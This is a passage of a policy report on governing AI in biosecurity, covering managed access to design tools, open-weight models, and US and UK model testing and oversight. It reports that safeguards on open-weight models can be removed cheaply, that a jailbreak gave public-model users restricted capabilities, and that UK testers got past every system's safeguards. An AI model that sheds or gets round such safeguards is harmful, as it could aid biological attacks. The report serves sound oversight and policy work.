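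The framework also leaves the choice of level to the developer, who may not know enough to judge it and may not want to choose a high one. Carter and Butchello say that a proper assessment takes expertise in how people make biological weapons, which few academic groups have, and that no best practice exists yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review with its own risk scale, describes its tiers as a rough guide for governance, not a validated score. Two honest developers could easily put similar tools at different levels. Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach levels 3 and 4, so an outside body could review those ratings without much expense.

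### What it would cost, and who might lose access

Registration for a tool at level 2 can be largely automatic, but checks at the higher levels take a person's time. If 1,000 people a year asked for a tool and each check took half an hour, the checks would take about 500 hours, roughly a quarter of a full-time job. A company can spare that time, but a university group whose software is the work of one doctoral student probably cannot, especially after the student leaves. The small organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies also mentioned hosting fees and the cost of lawyers to draft licences. Staff at American national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to manage access.

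Most scientific journals and many funders also expect authors to make their data and tools openly available. Several interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. A developer who restricts a tool may therefore have more work and a harder time publishing the result.

A shared platform could solve much of this by hosting many tools and checking each user once. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for such platforms and to offer cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. This is probably the most practical part of their proposal, since it gives academic developers a reason to cooperate. But foreign scientists might hesitate to join a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said that some researchers may not want to give their names, for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

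Managed access could help or hurt researchers in poorer countries. Checks on publications, grants and affiliation favour established institutions, as they do in managed access to chatbots. Interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. But a free API would help scientists who have no powerful computers or specialist programmers and so can make little use of downloadable weights. They would depend on a remote host that could start charging or withdraw the service, so a funder should secure long-term access before a platform replaces open release.

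CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is trying to deal with this as it builds an AI system for pandemic preparedness that combines data and tools from many sources. It wants to set clear, objective access criteria in advance, so that responsible users anywhere can get what they need. CEPI discussed the problem in March 2026 at a Nairobi workshop with the World Health Organization's African office. Published criteria would at least let rejected applicants see which requirement they had failed to meet.

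### Open-weight general-purpose models

Controls on design tools would achieve less if general-purpose models could do similar work or guide a beginner through using a specialist tool. A company's safeguards still apply to the general-purpose models it hosts, but open-weight models are now nearly as capable.

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, described a study of several such models in a 2026 interview with RAND. Her team found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Many capable actors could therefore obtain a strong model that no longer refused dangerous questions. Guerra stressed that information is only one small step towards an attack, and that it is very hard to test how much a model helps with the whole process.

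Other tests support the finding about capability. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with its best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A year later SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks SaferAI gave it, so it had almost no safeguards to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the general gap between open and closed models at less than a year.

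These comparisons measure answers rather than uplift, but they bear on how useful a company's guardrails are. A gap of a few months means a classifier on a hosted model mainly delays misuse, unless the open models that follow have lasting protections.

### Can a safeguard survive release?

Researchers hope to provide such protections mainly by filtering the training data or by making the model tamper-resistant, meaning difficult or expensive to alter for harmful use.

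Filtering training data is attractive for open models because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. *BioTIER* recommends leaving the most dangerous category of content out of the training data and having models refuse questions about it, while verified scientists with institutional oversight would keep access to a second, less restricted category. The evidence for filtering is strongest for design tools, where the tests of Evo 2 and ESM3 measured a clear loss of ability. General-purpose models are harder to filter because they learn biology from a great many texts, most of them useful to students and doctors. A filter would have to be narrow to avoid removing knowledge useful to medicine, and a model with internet access could still read papers that its developer left out.

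Tamper resistance is less certain still. Guerra called it the ideal but said it was unclear whether researchers would ever achieve it, and Epoch AI noted that there may be technical limits to how secure open weights can be. Neither considered the work pointless. Guerra pointed out that hosted models are not tamper-proof either. A protection that takes a skilled team months to defeat would still stop most people, but a regulator would be mistaken to treat either method as a guarantee.

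When a developer claims that a safeguard lasts, outsiders should therefore test it, with access to the weights, a fixed budget and permission to try to defeat it. They should measure how much ability they can recover and how much they spend doing so. Testers can use harmless biological stand-ins for much of this work, as the LessWrong post suggests, and keep the details private. Few developers do anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

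### What remains for a regulator to control

For an open model, the strongest point of control is the decision to publish. A regulator could require the developer to test the model after modifying it as a determined user could, rather than as released. The regulator would also need to decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result. Government bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States have acknowledged that restricting the release of frontier weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* found no clear mechanism for acting on that view. As an intermediate option, a developer could offer a model only through an API for some months, giving makers of vaccines and diagnostics a head start, and then publish the weights if tests and actual use revealed no serious problem.

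Governments have more influence over design tools through funding than through licences. Universities build most of the tools, often with public grants, and funders can require a risk assessment or managed access as a condition of a grant. Grant conditions would miss private developers, who are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considered notable than among the rest. A binding rule would also have to cover companies, and it could be short if it applied only to tools at the top two risk levels and new data at BDL-3 and BDL-4.

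A short list soon becomes outdated. Most of the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment. RAND is therefore developing a Risk Index Observatory to track new tools continuously, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for trusted government users. It also plans a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own tools, which RAND says will not serve as a safety certificate. If an agency had the power to add a tool to a legal list when the observatory rated it Red, monitoring would lead to a legal duty, a link missing from NTI's 2023 proposal. The agency would still need its own review, since a think tank's rating should not by itself restrict a scientist's work.

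These measures do not withdraw models and data that are already public, so part of the defence has to work without any control over AI. Guerra's team recommends managing access to information, keeping dangerous materials such as made-to-order DNA from people who might misuse them, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond quickly to an attack and trace its source. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. She thinks the prospect of others detecting an attack and identifying who was behind it is more likely to deter such a state.

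## United States federal oversight of models

The federal government can attach conditions to research grants, but it has no general power to require safeguards on an AI model. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not enacted any law giving agencies broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents have therefore made most of the policy through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress. A president can sign an order in a day, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Executive orders are therefore fast, but agile governance requires more than speed.

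### The computing threshold of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same month that NTI published its proposal. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), covered many risks, from fraud to national security threats. It required developers of very large models to report to the government on their plans, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming for dangerous capabilities.

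The duty depended on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the order set two interim thresholds, which applied until the Secretary of Commerce issued a definition. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models, but for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data it was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The Secretary could update the definition later.

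Evo 2, the DNA model from the Arc Institute, shows how the count works. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each token, which in a DNA model is one letter of sequence. About two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how the parameter should change. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens:

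6 × (40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives almost the same total, 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is more than 20 times the biological threshold. But President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, the month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2.

A computing threshold tracks the size of a model and the amount of its training data. Its great advantage is that a developer can calculate how much computing a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model does. But that amount does not depend on what the data contain. Evo 2 was far above the threshold even though its developers had left out the viruses that infect humans, and it performed poorly on them. A small tool with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion letters of viral sequence, would use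 about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. It would fall below the threshold by a factor of about 17,000, yet it might be more useful to an attacker than Evo 2.

The word "primarily" left another gap. A model trained on 40% biological sequences and 60% ordinary text would have been subject to the higher threshold, so its developer could have used almost a thousand times as much computing power before having to report. Further training is also hard to detect, because fine-tuning Evo 2 on human viruses might add very little to the total computing power used.

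These are good reasons not to base a guardrail on computing power alone, but they are weaker objections to Biden's use of a computing threshold to decide which developers had to report. An unnecessary report means some paperwork for the developer, and it gives officials a chance to ask about the data.

### The AI Action Plan and CAISI

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its firmest biosecurity measure would require institutions with federal research funding to order DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on assurances of compliance. For AI models, the Plan relied on testing led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including biological ones.

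In her guide for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins welcomed the testing but wanted CAISI to concentrate on pandemics. Companies were already running dozens of expensive biological evaluations, and a small agency that repeated them could spend its money on lesser dangers. She also wanted CAISI to offer tests for a very small number of biological design tools. It would choose them by their training data, generality and ability to work with other models, as well as by computing power, which would avoid the main weakness of the 2023 threshold.

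Other parts of the Plan could increase the risk. It encouraged open-weight models and proposed exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land, partly to train future biological models. Hopkins suggested leaving potential pandemic pathogens out of that programme or securing the data. The Plan's biosecurity measures did not require developers to put guardrails on models.

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be classified.

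CAISI cannot stop a release, whatever it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A developer that gets a bad result probably has good reasons to fix the problem, but it can choose not to.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains one recent public biological result, for the Chinese open-weight model that SaferAI also tested. CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to several models and measured how often they answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI's verdict is milder than SaferAI's, but the two organisations tested different things.

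CAISI left on the filters that ordinary users of the American models would encounter, which made the comparison realistic in one respect. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as anyone can. CAISI warned that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since a user with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. It also did not score whether the biological answers were correct, so the assessment provides evidence about safeguards but little about uplift.

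CAISI completed this work during a dispute over whether it should publish at all. In June, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials had CAISI take down the announcement of the May agreements and told it to stop issuing model assessments while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI (2026) still released the GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July. It also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with its British counterpart. Both reports were about Chinese models. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

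Some of the centre's work with outside partners has continued to appear. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, which built the test with the centre, ran it on about 30 models. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. A government would need the same kind of test to find out whether refusal training works in biology.

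The centre is also short of money and stable leadership. The White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, and his successor resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been filling in. Congress provides $10 million a year, and a two-year loan from a federal technology fund brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The Associated Press put the centre's regular budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

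Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked testing staff to report informally to one of its offices. This might bring the testers more influence and funding, but it might also let political staff soften or suppress findings. Without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether they had.

### A halt in June 2026

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the publishing dispute, on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified based on advanced cyber capability, so a model that was exceptionally dangerous in biology could fall outside the arrangement.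 The order also barred its use as authority for mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped two models by a different means, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company switched both off for its customers. A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported a jailbreak that gave users of the public model the abilities of the restricted one. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models.

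The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again within about two weeks and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though the press reported no formal order.

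Coverage of the halt focused on cyberattacks, but the halt also matters for biosecurity because the same public model relies on filters to block dangerous biology. It showed that the government can force a model offline almost immediately under existing law. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the halt, but Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which reflected a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president.

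The government could test a model and act quickly, but in June its testing and its actions were barely connected. It published no threshold from which the next developer could learn what to avoid. Export controls are also an awkward tool for biosecurity because they restrict foreigners, and an attacker may be a citizen.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous research

Trump had meanwhile used a separate order, Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, to control laboratory work. It suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous and required the White House science office to write a new policy. The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026.

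The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research with a biological agent falls under the ban if it can seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects or recreating an extinct one. Agencies may fund research that could have such results only after an independent body has reviewed it. Older policies relied more on lists of agents. The new approach can cover unlisted organisms, but scientists must make harder predictions.

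An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. A researcher's violation may count against their employer. Funding recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses. The review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous.

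Almost none of this applies to AI models. Suppose a virologist uses a design tool to generate a thousand variants of a virus on a computer. The policy does not prohibit her work or the tool's development, unless either involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. If she then applies for a federal grant to make variants that might infect a new host and cause serious harm, her institution must assess the risks and the independent body must review the project first.

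There is a reasonable case for regulating the making of viruses but not computer modelling of them. Most designs will not work, a computer file cannot infect anyone, and a ban on modelling would obstruct the vaccine research the policy is meant to allow. But this approach relies on the policy covering whoever makes the virus. A developer can publish a design tool for anyone in the world to use, including private laboratories that take no federal money. The policy only encourages those laboratories to adopt similar oversight and warns that they may otherwise find it harder to get federal funding later. Its drafters acknowledged that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research.

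Under the policy, the science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the intersection of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described this as the alternative to prohibiting funding for biological research that uses AI. The group has no stated power to impose requirements on developers. The science office must review the whole policy at least every four years, which is a long time given how quickly new design tools appear. It may revise the policy sooner, but the group's findings would not oblige it to.

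### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, in areas including biosecurity. Each would also have an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixed any problems.

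This is more than most of the companies had promised publicly about biology. An outside auditor might catch a lapse like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord is not a law, appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. The signatories will work out the standards among themselves, so a company could claim to comply whether it hired virologists to attack its classifiers or paid a consultant to read its policies.

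In the next public step, officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, but they leave open what counts as a sufficient biological safeguard and what the government will do if an auditor finds none.

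Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around early February 2027.

### Proposals for binding law

Bloomfield and co-authors argued in *Science* in 2024 that voluntary commitments were not enough on their own. They wanted national governments to pass laws setting mandatory rules for advanced biological models, to keep these models from contributing substantially to an epidemic or pandemic. Their proposed rules would have applied to models trained on especially sensitive data, including some tools that the 2023 threshold missed.

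Anthropic's framework of June 2026 focuses on companies instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Biological weapons are one of four risk categories, and a second part of the framework covers preparing society for attacks. These duties would suit the developers of models like Claude or GPT, but a university group with a small viral design tool would probably not count as a frontier developer. The *Science* proposal covers such tools better, so a legislature would need elements of both. Anthropic's plan also resembles what the company already does, so complying would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. Lawmakers should not reject the plan for that reason, but they should also hear from such rivals.

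The bills in Congress are more modest. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools to support AI research and promote innovation, and it includes provisions against the unintended use of AI for chemical, biological and other threats. The Congressional Research Service still listed the bill as proposed legislation in its November update.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into statute, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST. The House Science Committee amended the bill in late June. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override state AI laws. Most Democrats thought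 that provision too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Speed and reversal

The federal measures in force or under way at the end of 2026 give very different answers to the five questions about public oversight.

| Question | CAISI testing | Export controls | Research policy | White House Accord |
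|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | The Commerce Department | The White House and funding agencies | Each company, with standards the signatories agree |
| What triggers a duty? | Nothing; taking part is voluntary | A judgement about national security, with no published threshold for models | Federal funding and a plan to make or alter a dangerous agent | The company's signature |
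| Who checks compliance? | CAISI tests the model, but there is no duty to check | The Commerce Department | The institution, the funding agency and an independent review body | An auditor the company hires, and its board |
| What happens on a breach? | Nothing | Civil or criminal penalties | Loss of funds and up to five years' ineligibility | Embarrassment |
| How fast can the rule change? | As fast as the parties can renegotiate | Within days | Whenever the White House revises it, and at least every four years | As fast as the signatories can agree |

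The federal government requires no biological safeguards on general-purpose models. The measure with the most detailed rules and penalties mostly excludes AI models, and the measure that stopped two models had no published biological standard.

Executive orders can also take a long time to implement. Trump signed Executive Order 14292 in May 2025, but the research policy took until July 2026, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, about 20 months after the signing. The suspension of funding served as a safeguard in the interim. The government had no equivalent for AI models after January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement less than 15 months after it began. No federal reporting rule for biological models replaced it.

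The 2023 threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> was crude, but the Secretary of Commerce could have corrected it by changing the definition in the order. Revoking the order also removed the duty to report, and it followed a change of president, not a finding that biological models had become safer. Easy reversal has some value, since a Congress that had fixed the threshold in a statute might have left it there for a decade. But companies have little reason to build their systems around a rule that may end with the next election.

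Trump revoked Biden's order but renewed its requirement that federally funded scientists buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Hopkins and many others had supported that measure, and the government could enforce it simply through its own research budget. No comparable consensus exists on model safeguards, and the administration has changed course on them several times within a year. It expanded CAISI's agreements in May, restricted CAISI's publications and halted two models in June, and asked the industry to police itself in September.

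A statute would probably outlast a change of president. The AI Security and Innovation Act would be a small step toward lasting oversight because it would make the testers harder to remove, but it would not give them power to act on what they find.

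## The United Kingdom's testing institute and AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much better funded than CAISI, its American counterpart. But no law requires developers to give UK AISI their models or act on its findings, because Parliament has not passed an AI statute. Ministers rely instead on voluntary agreements with developers and on existing regulators, including those for data protection, competition and communications, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* explained in August 2026.

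Britain therefore gets most of its agility from technical bodies. The AI Security Institute can write a new test as soon as a new kind of model appears, without a consultation or a vote. Its job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, offers recruits "unique agility" and direct lines to the prime minister's office. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of the technology compared with governments keeps her awake.

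### How the institute tests a model

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute evaluates models before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers. The institute had tested more than 30 models by then. Early access to a model is valuable because the developer can still change the model and its filters before the public uses them.

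The institute asks models open-ended biology questions about general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques, and compares their answers with those of people who have a PhD or similar experience. These experts scored 38%, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Models first matched that score in 2024, and by the time of the report they exceeded it by up to 60%. This puts the highest score at about 61%, so even the best model missed more than a third of the questions.

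In other tests, which are closer to practical work, testers ask models for protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and for help when an experiment has gone wrong. Models began to write accurate protocols in late 2024, and the AI Security Institute later confirmed that people could carry them out in a laboratory. The best models were up to 90% better than human experts at solving laboratory problems.

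The institute also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for viral recovery (recreating a virus from scratch), according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is close to the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks, and both results concern written work.

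The government went further and announced that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. The 2025 randomized trial is a reason for caution about this claim, because a beginner's success with a model is evidence of uplift only if similar people fail without one. The institute's figures also describe models that are now a year old. The government planned to publish a second Trends Report by the summer of 2027.

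Red-teamers test the safeguards separately, and the institute publishes how much effort they need. The time they took to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If the work once took ten minutes, it would now take nearly seven hours, about a working day for a specialist. That would discourage a casual user, and a beginner would presumably need longer. But seven hours is little time for someone patient enough to attempt a biological weapon. The institute could still get past the safeguards on every system it tested, though some companies' safeguards held up better than others'.

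The testers then tell the developer about the weaknesses so its engineers can fix them before many people use the model. This is the institute's fastest way to influence a guardrail, because a company can retrain a classifier without waiting for an official decision.

Publication is slower and less specific. The Trends Report describes changes across the industry and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. When an MP asked which companies had given the institute their latest models before release, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test. Outsiders may therefore not know whether the institute tested a particular model or whether the company fixed any problems the institute found.

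### Three weeks without American models

Events in September 2026 showed how easily the institute could lose its access. For the first time, Anthropic released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without sharing it with the institute beforehand, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Trump administration then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

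The administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that Narayan announced the next day that testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption was short, but a company can release a model in less time.

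A British law would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, which would give developers that want British customers a strong reason to cooperate. But it could not easily make an American company hand over a model that the US government had told it to keep. Britain would then have to either wait for the model or make an exception.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

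In October 2026 the government announced a second technical body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. It is part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative that also includes the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, the government's defence laboratory and the life sciences industry. The Hindustan Times put the Initiative's budget at £165 million. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the Lab gets £100 million of this, and the other £65 million is for biological surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.

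OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised the Lab up to twice as much as the government is giving it, but the government's announcement mentions no cash from either company. According to the announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, OpenAI commits £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic commits up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits are prepaid allowances for using a company's own models. The Lab cannot use them to pay virologists or to buy access to a rival's models, and their value depends on prices that the company sets. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will supply its biological models.

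The Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. The government wants it to have enough autonomy to work as fast as a company that combines AI and biology. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

British hospitals already use respiratory metagenomics to detect infections earlier. A laboratory sequences the genetic material in a patient's sample instead of testing for one suspected microbe at a time, so it can find infections that doctors didn't think to look for. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a yearly progress report, reports an average diagnosis time of seven hours in a project across 18 hospital sites, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The Health Security Agency also uses AI tools to predict which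 strains of bird flu might jump to people. The Lab could build on both, for instance by training a model to detect an unfamiliar sequence appearing in several hospitals in the same week.

Testing models remains the job of the AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million in the same package as the Lab. The Lab has no stated role in checking guardrails, whether by testing companies' models, red-teaming their filters or advising on releases. Its only announced regulatory work is with the medicines regulator, on health emergencies and AI-designed medicines. The Hindustan Times went beyond the government's text when it described one of the Lab's two objectives as making sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

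Still, better detection would help whichever model an attacker had used, including an open-weight model that nobody can switch off, and it does not require developers to cooperate. But it helps only after somebody has released a pathogen, whereas a good guardrail might prevent the attack.

### Sandboxes for engineering biology

British regulators also use sandboxes to learn about products while they are still new. In October 2024 the government set up the Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals for new technologies. One of its first priorities was engineering biology, the design of living systems for practical uses such as food, medicines and materials. The Office helps the regulators that approve products and presses them to move faster, but does not approve products itself.

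The Food Standards Agency's sandbox for cell-cultivated products, which are foods such as meat grown from animal cells instead of livestock, is a good example. In early 2025 the agency chose eight companies for the sandbox and gave itself two years to complete safety assessments of two products. Its scientists work with the companies and with academics on questions such as nutrition, allergies and new hazards in production, and the agency can turn the answers into guidance for every applicant. The companies still need authorisation before they can sell the food, so customers do not bear the risk of the experiment.

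The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, has proposed a sandbox that would give companies "time-limited flexibility" from parts of data protection law to test ideas that might otherwise be impossible, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. For example, a company with a tool for detecting outbreaks might apply to try it on patient records in ways the ordinary rules do not clearly allow. At the end of the trial, the company would have to stop or show that the rule should change.

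The food agency's method would suit some biological guardrails better. A regulator could ask five developers of design tools to try the same identity check for six months, count the legitimate scientists it delayed or turned away, and revise the check before making it compulsory.

### Can a dependent tester be independent?

The AI Security Institute and the Lab both need things that only AI companies can provide, and their ties to these companies go beyond access. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Microsoft have since pledged money to its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control, according to Capacity's *UK launches 40m moonshot AI lab to challenge the US and China*. The institute also partners with Microsoft on testing safeguards. Staff also move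 between government and the companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who now works at Anthropic, praising the new Lab on the company's behalf.

A tester who will soon ask a company for access to its next model has a reason to criticize the last one less harshly, though none of this proves that anyone has softened a finding.

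One argument for staying close to the companies is that it brings speed and expertise. Testers see models early, can talk to the engineers who built the filters, and can recruit specialists who want to work on the newest systems. A more distant regulator might wait months for the same information and understand less of it. The institute has also published results that companies would not have publicized themselves, including the finding that it could get past every system's safeguards.

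Depending on companies for access is more serious than depending on them for money. The institute gets its funding from the government, so it could give up a company's contribution to one research programme and carry on testing, but it cannot buy a model that a developer refuses to share. A legal right to test would help, and the institute could still cooperate informally with developers where that works well. For the Lab, the cheapest protection is enough public money for computing for its scientists to choose the model that works best, including an open-weight one.

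Parliament has also had difficulties with the institute. In a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), who chairs a House of Commons committee, complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. MPs may find it even harder to question the Lab, which will be outside government.

### The call for an AI bill

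In another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2025) promised in July 2025 that the government "will bring forward AI legislation". It had still not done so in September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee, which cannot compel ministers to introduce a bill, cited the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

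The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill that month to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get round human authorities. A chatbot that helped a novice grow a dangerous virus would probably fall outside that definition, since the harm would come from the novice. Bills without government support, like this one, rarely become law.

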